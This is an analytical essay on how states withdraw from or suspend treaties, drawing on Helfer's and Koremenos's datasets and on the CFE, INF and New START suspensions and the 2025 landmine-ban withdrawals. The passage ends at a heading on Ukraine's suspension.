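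Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, observes that few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten fines or other sanctions. Once a state has left by following the withdrawal procedure, the treaty's own sanctions no longer apply if it refuses to perform, and the other parties cannot claim a breach that would justify breaking their own obligations in return. The main drawbacks of a lawful exit are therefore lost benefits, damage to the state's reputation and pressure outside the treaty.

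Helfer sees arguments both ways on whether leaving a treaty harms a government's reputation. A government that leaves openly, follows the rules and explains itself shows some respect for law, especially if it could have cheated in secret. But abandoning a major treaty may damage its standing more than breaking one obligation would. Later evidence suggests that withdrawal does cause damage, though the damage varies. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a dataset of UN-registered treaties and a case study of France's withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of forces. Schmidt argues that withdrawal damages relations with the treaty's other members in particular, and that they ratify fewer agreements with the departing state afterwards.

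If Schmidt is right, leaving a treaty hurts a state's prospects for future agreements even when nobody formally punishes it. But there is no reason to expect that harm to be large enough to deter withdrawal on a pretext, yet small enough to permit it in a real emergency. The harm also matters little to a government that wants few future agreements, as North Korea's case suggests.

Rosendorff and Milner note that arms treaties, such as the ABM Treaty, seldom allow temporary escape. They suggest that domestic pressure on arms control is usually weaker and less volatile than pressure on trade, so leaders have less need of escape. This may be part of the reason, but the larger uncertainty in arms control is about rivals. The London naval treaties did allow a kind of escape, with escalator clauses that responded to foreign shipbuilding. A likelier explanation is that temporary escape from an arms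 treaty is harder to undo, because a government can remove a tariff after a year but keeps what it learned from a weapons test.

Leaving out an exit clause has not worked well either. Helfer describes several states that left organisations whose rules had no such clause, including Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies, which left the World Health Organization around 1950. They later returned, and the organisations treated them as members that had temporarily stopped taking part. The departures fit Rosendorff and Milner's prediction that an agreement breaks under pressure if it is too rigid, although the states came back partly because the organisations were willing to overlook their departure.

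### How often states leave

Legal scholars long assumed that states hardly ever leave treaties. Helfer tested this with a database of withdrawal notices given between 1945 and 2004 for treaties with more than two parties. The notices came from the records of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other sources. The database excludes treaties without an exit clause and notices that states retracted before they took effect.

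Withdrawing from treaties is uncommon but a normal part of treaty practice. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, states left multilateral treaties once every ten days on average. Withdrawals as a share of all ratifications to date stayed roughly constant or declined slightly over the last fifty years of the period studied, so the growing number of withdrawals mostly reflects the growing number of treaties and states.

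Withdrawals were concentrated in a small share of treaties. Only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member to withdrawal. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many parties at once. That is plausible, but comparing the 1,547 withdrawals with these 191 treaties somewhat overstates the concentration, because some of the withdrawals were from treaties that date from before 1945. Older treaties are also more likely to have lost a member, partly because states have had longer to leave them. Of the 265 treaties concluded in the first five years after the war, 14% had lost at least one.

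These figures offer little direct evidence about arms control. Helfer excluded two-party treaties, so the count omits the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. A large but unknown share of the withdrawals were routine. Foreign ministries sometimes clear out obsolete agreements, and some labour and shipping treaties require a state to leave the old version when it joins the new one. The database counts such a withdrawal the same as an exit from a nuclear treaty.

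### Exit terms and notice periods

According to Helfer, *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, most of them between two states, and found that 60% had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months.

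Koremenos and Nau also asked why the terms differ. They distinguished *enforcement problems*, in which each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply, from *commitment problems*, in which a government worries that it or its successors will later want to abandon the policy. Agreements that dealt with enforcement problems tended to have longer notice periods, while those that dealt with commitment problems tended to have longer waiting periods after joining, during which a party may not leave.

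The finding on notice fits the model because advance warning reduces the head start that makes a sudden exit attractive. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) makes a similar argument about environmental treaties, which have struggled to attract enough members. An exit clause with a long notice period assures a state that it can leave if conditions change and that others can't leave suddenly.

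Arms control treaties fit the pattern less well. They face a textbook enforcement problem, yet the NPT and several related treaties require only about three months' notice. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests four months for an AI treaty and calculates that this would be at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data; three months is shorter still. The notice periods are probably short because a long one would make an endangered state keep its promise while the danger grows. States that accept limits on weapons seem to have cared more about being able to leave quickly in an emergency than about stopping others from doing so.

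Koremenos (2016) later repeated the work with a larger sample in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, and reports that 70% of the agreements had withdrawal provisions and 19% had escape clauses. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had neither clause and no limit on their duration. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that the book again finds longer notice periods for enforcement problems and longer waiting periods for commitment problems. This makes the result more credible, but it is not independent confirmation, because Koremenos led both studies and had to judge which problem each agreement addressed.

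### What the counts cannot show about motives

These datasets can't be used to determine how many exits were pretextual. Most exit clauses do not require a reason, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives only the treaty and the date. Arms control treaties are the main exception, but a state withdrawing on a pretext would falsify its stated reasons. Helfer concedes that finding the motive requires historical research on each case. For the American withdrawal of 2001, the most useful evidence was what President Bush had said in the months before the notice.

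Even a complete list of exits would not show what states were trying to achieve. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to force changes, and later rejoined both. It also gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, but obtained new rules on airlines' liability and cancelled the notice before it took effect. In a count of exits, the first two cases look permanent. Helfer's data omit the third, along with threats that never became formal notices.

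The effect of exit clauses is also hard to infer from how often states leave. If few states leave a treaty with strict exit terms, the terms may have deterred them, or the treaty may have required so little that nobody wanted to leave. Exit terms also partly reflect bargaining power. Timothy Meyer, in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), argues that a state that expects to grow stronger loses more by accepting provisions that make exit harder, because it gives up the chance to use its future strength to demand better terms. An easy exit clause may therefore exist only because a rising power insisted on it.

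Research on human rights treaties has come closest to distinguishing sincere from insincere use of a clause, because scholars can compare a government's claims with its later conduct. Many of these treaties let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer describes a study he co-authored of such suspensions from 1976 to 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use the clauses, and they usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that faced few constraints at home gave less information and kept suspensions going for years. Eric Neumayer (2011) found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies but found no such increase in democracies.

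The difference seems to come from domestic courts and voters rather than from the treaties' own monitoring. If the same is true of arms control, identical exit terms will restrain some governments much more than others. But arms control may differ, since courts rarely review military decisions and voters may reward a leader who abandons a treaty with a rival.

The samples also contain only agreements that states concluded and registered. *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets*, Koremenos's appendix to the 2016 book, discusses whether such a sample represents the agreements that theories of treaty design are about. The gap could be serious for exit clauses, because the data would omit any treaty that failed when its negotiators could not agree on how states could leave it.

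## Suspension of the INF Treaty in 2019 and of New START in 2023

In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), and in December it stopped implementing the treaty, which had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. Russia set no date for resuming, whereas the favoured response to suspected cheating in economists' models is a short suspension of fixed length. The United States suspended the INF Treaty on similarly open-ended terms in 2019, and Russia did the same to New START in 2023.

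### Conventional forces in Europe, 2007–2023

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in 1990. It allowed each bloc 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also limited combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected one another's bases. Under Article XIX, a party could withdraw on 150 days' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual condition in arms control treaties. The article also specified one event that would justify withdrawal, another party's build-up of exempt equipment large enough to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces.

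By 2007 the treaty's limits no longer matched the alliances. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved and its eastern European members had joined NATO, as had Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which were not parties to the treaty. An adapted version, signed in 1999, would have replaced the bloc limits with national ones. Russia ratified it, but NATO's members refused to until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia cited this delay, NATO's enlargement and American plans to station forces in Bulgaria and Romania as exceptional circumstances affecting its security.

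Most of these complaints were about a changed balance of power, for which the treaty's remedy was withdrawal. Russia instead announced a suspension, giving the 150 days' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. The other parties objected that the treaty gave Russia no right to suspend.

NATO's members kept offering Russia their data for almost four years. The United States stopped in November 2011, and its allies followed. Because the treaty had many members, they could withhold data from Russia alone, and they continued to share it with the other parties.

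Russia never resumed implementing the CFE Treaty. It left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023, which took effect on 7 November, almost sixteen years after the suspension. NATO's members then suspended the treaty too. The United States argued that Russia's exit and its war against Ukraine had fundamentally changed circumstances essential to the parties' consent, a ground for suspension under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The treaty still formally exists, but it no longer limits the armies it was written to limit.

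### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, whether nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Their right to inspect each other ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so neither could send inspectors when a dispute later arose.

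In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. By 2017 it was also accusing Russia of deploying the missile. The treaty let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each set of tests might have looked lawful by itself, but together they revealed a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

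Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers the missile's canister and launcher at a park near Moscow. The United States declined to attend, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its canister.

Russia made accusations in return, the most serious of which concerned the American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. These sites use the Mk 41 launcher, the same type from which American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. Russia also argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the target missiles in American defence tests were intermediate-range missiles. The United States answered that a drone, unlike a cruise missile, returns to base, and that the treaty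 allowed the targets.

President Donald Trump said on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to full and verifiable compliance. Russia continued to deny any violation. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August.

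### Why the United States used both routes

Under withdrawal alone, the United States would have remained bound by the treaty for six more months while, by the US account, Russia was deploying the missile. Suspension for material breach took effect at once, and the Pentagon said it would begin making components that the treaty had barred.

Suspension alone was also weak because it depended on an accusation that Russia denied and no court would judge. The treaty's supreme-interests clause let the United States judge its own grounds for withdrawing. If Russia had shown that the 9M729 was lawful, it would have undermined the suspension but could not have stopped the withdrawal as easily. The notice period also gave Russia six months to comply, during which the United States could still have revoked its notice.

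The United States gained little from the early freedom. It did not flight-test a ground-launched missile of prohibited range until 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended. The missile was fired from a Mk 41 launcher, which made Russia's complaint about the launcher look less far-fetched, although the Pentagon said that this was not the system deployed in Romania.

The American motives were also mixed. When Trump announced his decision, he complained about China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty, and American commanders had told Congress that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate it if China were a party. The United States could have sincerely believed that Russia was violating the treaty and still have wanted to leave mainly so that it could deploy missiles in Asia. Pompeo's ultimatum implied that the United States would stay if Russia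 gave up the 9M729, but Russia never did, so it is unknown whether the United States would have stayed.

### Russia's mirror suspension and its moratorium

President Vladimir Putin replied on the day of the American suspension that Russia would suspend the treaty too. This kind of *mirror suspension* carries little legal risk for the second state. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, a valid suspension of a two-party treaty releases both parties from performing it. If the American suspension was lawful, it had already released Russia, and if it was unlawful, Russia could claim an American breach. Russia did not have to admit anything about the 9M729 in either case.

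Suspending a treaty in response to a violation has a serious drawback, as the INF Treaty shows. The United States had accused Russia of having a missile that the treaty banned, and the U.S. suspension lifted that ban for as long as it lasted.

Putin also said Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected this moratorium, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO showed similar restraint, and proposed mutual inspections of Russian bases in Kaliningrad and American missile-defence sites in Europe. The two sides never agreed on inspections.

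The United States took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk missiles, to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and left it there. That July it announced plans to station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 1 August 2025 Putin said that the Oreshnik had entered service. Three days later Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that the country no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

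The trigger was easy to observe because the United States had announced the Philippine deployment itself. But Russia did not limit its response to Asia, where the launcher was, so a local deployment affected other regions, as could also happen under the London treaty of 1930. The order of events in August 2025 also suggests that Russia had the missile ready and ended its promise when keeping it became inconvenient. That October, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the original American charge about the missile's range was correct.

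### What Russia stopped under New START

New START gave each government a great deal of information about the other's nuclear forces. Each could make 18 on-site inspections a year and received a full declaration of the other's missiles, bombers and warheads every six months. Each also had to notify the other of changes in between, such as moving a missile into storage. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

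Inspections had by then been stopped for almost three years. The two governments agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States announced an inspection in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities under a clause that, in the American view, covered only specific problems at specific sites. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the parties discussed disputes, and then failed to hold it within the required 45 days. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia did so because it objected to American statements and actions over Ukraine. Early in 2023 the United States found Russia in non-compliance over both the inspections and the meeting.

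Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and it took effect a week later. Russia stopped sending the six-monthly data and the notifications. It continued to refuse inspections and commission meetings, which ended the exchange of telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights. But it promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits until the treaty expired, and to keep announcing missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

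### Russia's grounds

Washington had thought that Putin might announce a complete withdrawal, according to Bugos (2023) in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. He suspended the treaty instead, and the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the United States had committed a material breach and that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

Russia alleged that the United States had breached the treaty by removing more than 100 American weapons from the treaty's count. It said the United States had done this by renaming them or declaring them converted to non-nuclear use, without letting Russia verify the conversion properly. Bugos lists 56 launchers for submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. The State Department replied that it had exhibited the converted items and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed.

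If Russia was right, the violation was large. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, the most the treaty permitted, so another 97 would have put it 12 per cent over a central limit. But Russia had made this complaint for years before it agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty until 2026. Johnson quotes its Foreign Ministry as saying then that the extension preserved "a balance of interests". By agreeing to the extension, Russia may have lost the right to invoke the breach. It could answer that it had never stopped protesting, which is probably why its 2023 statement stressed that it had raised the issue many times.

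Russia's argument that circumstances had changed began with the preamble to New START, which refers to indivisible security and mutual trust. The Russian Foreign Ministry said the United States had destroyed this basis for the treaty by seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. It also complained about American missile defences and the nuclear forces of Britain and France.

None of this fits Article 62 well. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons when Russia signed in 2010, and Russia issued a statement at the time warning about missile defences, so it had foreseen that problem. The worst of the hostility followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of an obligation to the other party. The invasion violated the UN Charter, whose obligations Russia owes to all members.

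Russia's most persuasive complaint was that the United States had helped Ukraine attack some of the bomber bases that New START opened to American inspectors. A government at war understandably wants to keep its enemy's main supplier away from such bases. But Russia had exempted all its sites from inspection in August 2022, months before the first Ukrainian drone strikes on those bases in December. It could also have dealt with the danger by exempting only the bases under attack, as the treaty allowed.

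Russia said it could reverse the suspension if the United States made "honest efforts towards general de-escalation". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia wanted an end to American support for Ukraine, and talks that included France and Britain. The United States could not have met these terms by complying with New START. Heather Williams, an analyst quoted by Bugos, thought that Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage over Ukraine. Russia's conditions for ending the suspension support her reading more than the legal argument does.

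### Whether a state can suspend a treaty that only allows withdrawal

New START has no suspension clause, as Bugos and Johnson both point out, but that alone does not make Russia's suspension illegal. The INF Treaty had no such clause either, and the United States suspended it for material breach, a ground for suspension under general international law.

It is harder to say whether a withdrawal clause includes a right to suspend. New START's clause, reprinted in Eurasia Review's *Implications Of The New START Suspension*, used the standard supreme-interests wording and required three months' notice. If Russia could end the treaty, it seems odd that it could not take the milder step of suspending it. In 2001, Yoo and Delahunty reasoned the same way about the American president's powers.

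The argument leaves out how the withdrawal procedure protects the other party. A state that withdraws must give its reasons, wait, and release its rival from every limit. Russia gave notice on the day its suspension took effect, closed its bases to inspectors and stopped its reports, but still wanted the United States to observe the treaty's limits. If the withdrawal clause allowed this, any party could keep the parts of a treaty that restrained its rival and drop the parts it found inconvenient. That is why the general law ordinarily requires a state to apply a treaty's exit right to the whole treaty.

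Russia therefore had to justify its suspension under general international law, and the United States had to dispute that justification. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) answered the Russian accusations and maintained that Russia remained bound. This position was consistent with the U.S. suspension of the INF Treaty if Russia had broken that treaty and the United States had not broken New START. The record supports the United States on most points, but the dispute about converted launchers was technical and no neutral body examined it.

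The procedure was also weak, because Russia did not wait the three months that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires. The United States had allowed only two months in 2019, though it had been accusing Russia of violations for years. The United States has never ratified the Convention, so Article 65 could bind the two countries only if it reflects customary law, which courts dispute.

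### The American countermeasures

The United States responded by withholding what Russia was withholding, without suspending the treaty itself. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four measures, which it calls proportionate and reversible.

| Start date | What the United States withheld | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
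| 30 March 2023 | Its six-monthly data | Russia lost detailed figures on bases and weapons, but the United States published its totals on 15 May |
| 1 June 2023 | Notifications about the location and status of weapons | Russia stopped receiving updates, except launch and exercise notices under agreements of 1988 and 1989 |
| 1 June 2023 | Inspections, by revoking and refusing visas and aircraft clearances | Little, since Russia had not announced an inspection since February 2020 |
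| 1 June 2023 | Telemetry from missile tests | Little, since the treaty required telemetry only by agreement and Russia would not discuss it |

The US decision to respond with countermeasures, rather than suspension, mattered more than the specific measures it took. If the United States had accepted Russia's suspension, or suspended New START itself over Russia's breach, it would have freed Russia from the limit of 1,550 warheads, just as the INF suspension freed Russia from the missile ban. Because it treated the treaty as in force, the United States could continue to call any excess warheads a violation. It also remained bound by the treaty and said it was still observing the limits.

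*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* records a further reason from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, who said the steps would stop Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to obey. That is a fair political reason, but denying a benefit is not a lawful aim for a countermeasure. Other officials did give compliance as the aim, but they had little leverage because Russia had already decided it could do without American data and inspections.

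The loss of information soon made it harder to tell whether Russia was keeping its promise to stay within the limits. Its last declaration, from September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024, but said it might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The count can change through routine events, such as the navy removing a submarine's warheads when it leaves for maintenance.

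Before Russia suspended New START, American inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which satellites cannot do. They could check up to ten missiles a year. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt, but they would have reduced it. In December 2024, Russia reaffirmed that it would respect the treaty's limits but refused to discuss the American concern. The department did not find that Russian non-compliance threatened national security.

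Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, criticises the treaty's advocates for defending it strongly before the Senate and then saying little about Russia's violations. The State Department did report the violations publicly every year, but the only consequence for Russia was losing the same information that it withheld. Johnson argues almost the opposite, that the United States should observe the limits after expiry even if Russia exceeds them, unless Russia gains a significant military advantage. This seems sensible for a few extra warheads, since neither side's security depends on them. But the United States would have to notice when a small excess becomes a large one, which is harder without inspections.

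### A ratification withdrawn to match

Russia also applied the idea of mirroring to nuclear tests. It ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. The United States signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. In his speech suspending New START, Putin said Russia had to be ready to test if the United States did, according to RFE/RL's *West Warns Of Instability As Putin Suspends Russian Participation In Nuclear Treaty* (2023). On 2 November 2023 he signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification. He and other officials presented the withdrawal as matching the American position.

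The test ban was not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires had not ratified it. Russia was therefore not leaving a binding treaty and did not need the withdrawal clause. It remained a signatory and said it would keep running its monitoring stations. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Russian officials said Russia would not test unless the United States did.

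No recent American act had triggered this step. The United States had been in the same position for 24 years, so Russia could have made the same argument at almost any time since it ratified. The step also did not bring American ratification any closer. On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, and within a week Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing for a Russian test. The treaty's future now also depends partly on China, because the United States has accused it of resuming tests, and the two countries have discussed this quietly during 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

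### New START's limits after the treaty

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one.

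Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. Russia's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* said it was unclear whether the two sides had agreed not to add warheads. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

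Lavrov's promise resembles the missile moratorium of 2019. Russia alone decides whether the United States has exceeded the limits, and it no longer receives the data that would help it decide. Each side has also lost the means to show the other that it has added no warheads.

Russia and the United States could both deploy more warheads fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could raise its land-based force from 400 warheads to at most 800, though some of that increase would take years. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, which would take many months. Crews could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Loading every system fully could nearly double both deployed arsenals, but it would leave planners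 with less flexibility, and the federation thinks it highly unlikely.

The United States has kept this option open. The day after the expiry, Under Secretary for Arms Control Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference that the country could use its stored weapons "if directed by the president". The Air Force was prepared to put more warheads on its missiles and make all its B-52s nuclear-capable again, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. In July 2025, Congress had already provided $62 million toward reopening submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START. In May 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still described a Russian increase as a possibility, while listing the United States, Britain and France among the countries that had decided to enlarge their arsenals.

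Washington's main objection to keeping the old limits is that they do not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal, both of which DiNanno wanted a treaty to include. In February, China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the United States and Russia had to cut their larger arsenals first, and urged the United States to accept Russia's offer. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States abandoned the limits first.

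By late September formal talks had still not begun. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits on weapons, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). But Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it takes part in arms control, a change that the Arms Control Association noted.

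### Whether suspension restored compliance

Suspension did not bring any state back into compliance in these disputes. The reasons differ, so the record is weaker evidence against suspension than it first appears. In 2007 Russia wanted a different treaty, and NATO would not ratify one while Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova. In 2019 the United States announced its withdrawal along with its suspension, so Russia had little reason to destroy a missile it would be free to keep once the withdrawal took effect in August. In 2023 Russia demanded a change in American policy towards Ukraine.

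The American response to Russia's suspension of New START was the closest thing to a fair test. The United States asked only for what the treaty required, offered to reverse its own measures and kept the offer open until the treaty expired. The response failed, although the United States had succeeded in the earlier dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, when it kept the ABM Treaty in operation and withheld another agreement that Gorbachev wanted. Russia under Putin had some use for the data and inspections it lost, but the war in Ukraine mattered much more to it, and it did not want further arms control enough to drop its demands there.

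How much information each suspension cut off depended on how much the treaty still provided. The INF suspension ended no inspections, because those had stopped in 2001. Russia lost access to other armies' data only four years after it suspended the CFE Treaty, and the remaining parties still had each other's. New START lost all its verification within months because it had only two parties, and when one stopped sharing information, the other did too. Only the launch notifications continued, because they were required by the separate 1988 agreement. Negotiators who expect a future dispute could put their most important reporting duties in a separate treaty, so that a government can suspend the weapons limits without also cutting off the information.

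## Leaving the landmine ban because Russia never joined, 2025–2026

Between June and August 2025, five European states gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, and Ukraine announced that it had suspended the treaty. Their concern was Russia, which has laid these mines across Ukraine on a large scale but never joined the treaty. None of them accused another member of breaking it. They therefore needed grounds other than a breach, which the United States and Russia had relied on when they suspended the INF Treaty and New START.

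### Article 20 and its wartime rule

The treaty is usually called the Ottawa Convention, after the city where 122 states signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997. Earlier UN talks on mines had required every state's agreement and produced only modest limits. Canada and other small and middle powers therefore worked with campaign groups to negotiate a complete ban outside those talks, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The negotiations were quick, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty.

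Article 1 of the treaty commits each member "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, according to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Members must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they may not attach reservations to the treaty.

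Article 20 of the treaty lets a member withdraw for any reason, without having to decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must send the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council a "full explanation of the reasons" for leaving. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months end, the treaty binds it until the conflict ends.

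Armies lay mines mostly in wartime, so a ban that members could drop once a war began would protect few people. Article 20's rule depends on whether a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, so a state that gives notice in peacetime remains bound if a neighbour attacks it in the fifth month. The rule also treats a victim of aggression the same as an aggressor. The 1949 Geneva Conventions have a similar rule, but it depends on whether the state is at war when it gives notice. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons combines a wartime rule like Article 20's with the supreme-interests clause and twelve months' notice.

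### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. The Government of Estonia (2025) told the other members about the recommendation that June. Finland left too.

| State | Ratified or acceded | Notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
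| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania addressed Russia's absence from the treaty most directly. In its notice, printed in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), it argued that Russia had not signed and had used many types of mine in Ukraine, which is a member, so membership did not guarantee a country against mines on its territory. Lithuania also expected mines to slow an invader and wear down the discipline of enemy soldiers.

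Estonia described its withdrawal as "a limited and proportionate response to an acute and ongoing threat" from Russia (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that Estonia should not limit its weapons unilaterally when Russia had not joined the landmine ban (quoted in Brovko, *Estonia voted to withdraw from the Convention*). Latvia wrote that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had shown disregard for borders, and that no alternative could replace what mines added to Latvia's defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025).

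Poland named both Russia and Belarus. It argued in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that hostile states could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". But Belarus is a party to the treaty, so this asymmetry formally exists only with Russia.

Finland gave its reasons in one short paragraph, printed in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025). The paragraph cited a worse security situation and the need to prepare for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare", but named no country. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) lists Finland among the five states that cited the danger from Russia. Nobody rejected the notice for being too brief, so the treaty's requirement of a "full explanation" seems easy to meet in practice.

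Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small explosives. Its Article 20 has the same six-month period and wartime rule as the landmine ban. Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the defence ministers' recommendation on mines. Lithuania said it had signed early in the hope that the rest of the region would follow, but that one country, which it did not name, had stayed out, attacked Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024).

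All five states joined the landmine ban knowing that Russia had not, and Finland and Poland did so in 2012, four years after Russia's war with Georgia. Russia was still outside the ban when they decided to leave, but they had come to think it more likely that they would have to fight Russia.

After leaving the convention, some of these states moved towards having mines again. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that Finland could now start planning to reintroduce them. According to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025), Lithuania's defence ministry had said it would begin talks after the withdrawal on buying or producing mines. Both countries reportedly intended to supply Ukraine as well as themselves.

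### Ukraine's suspension

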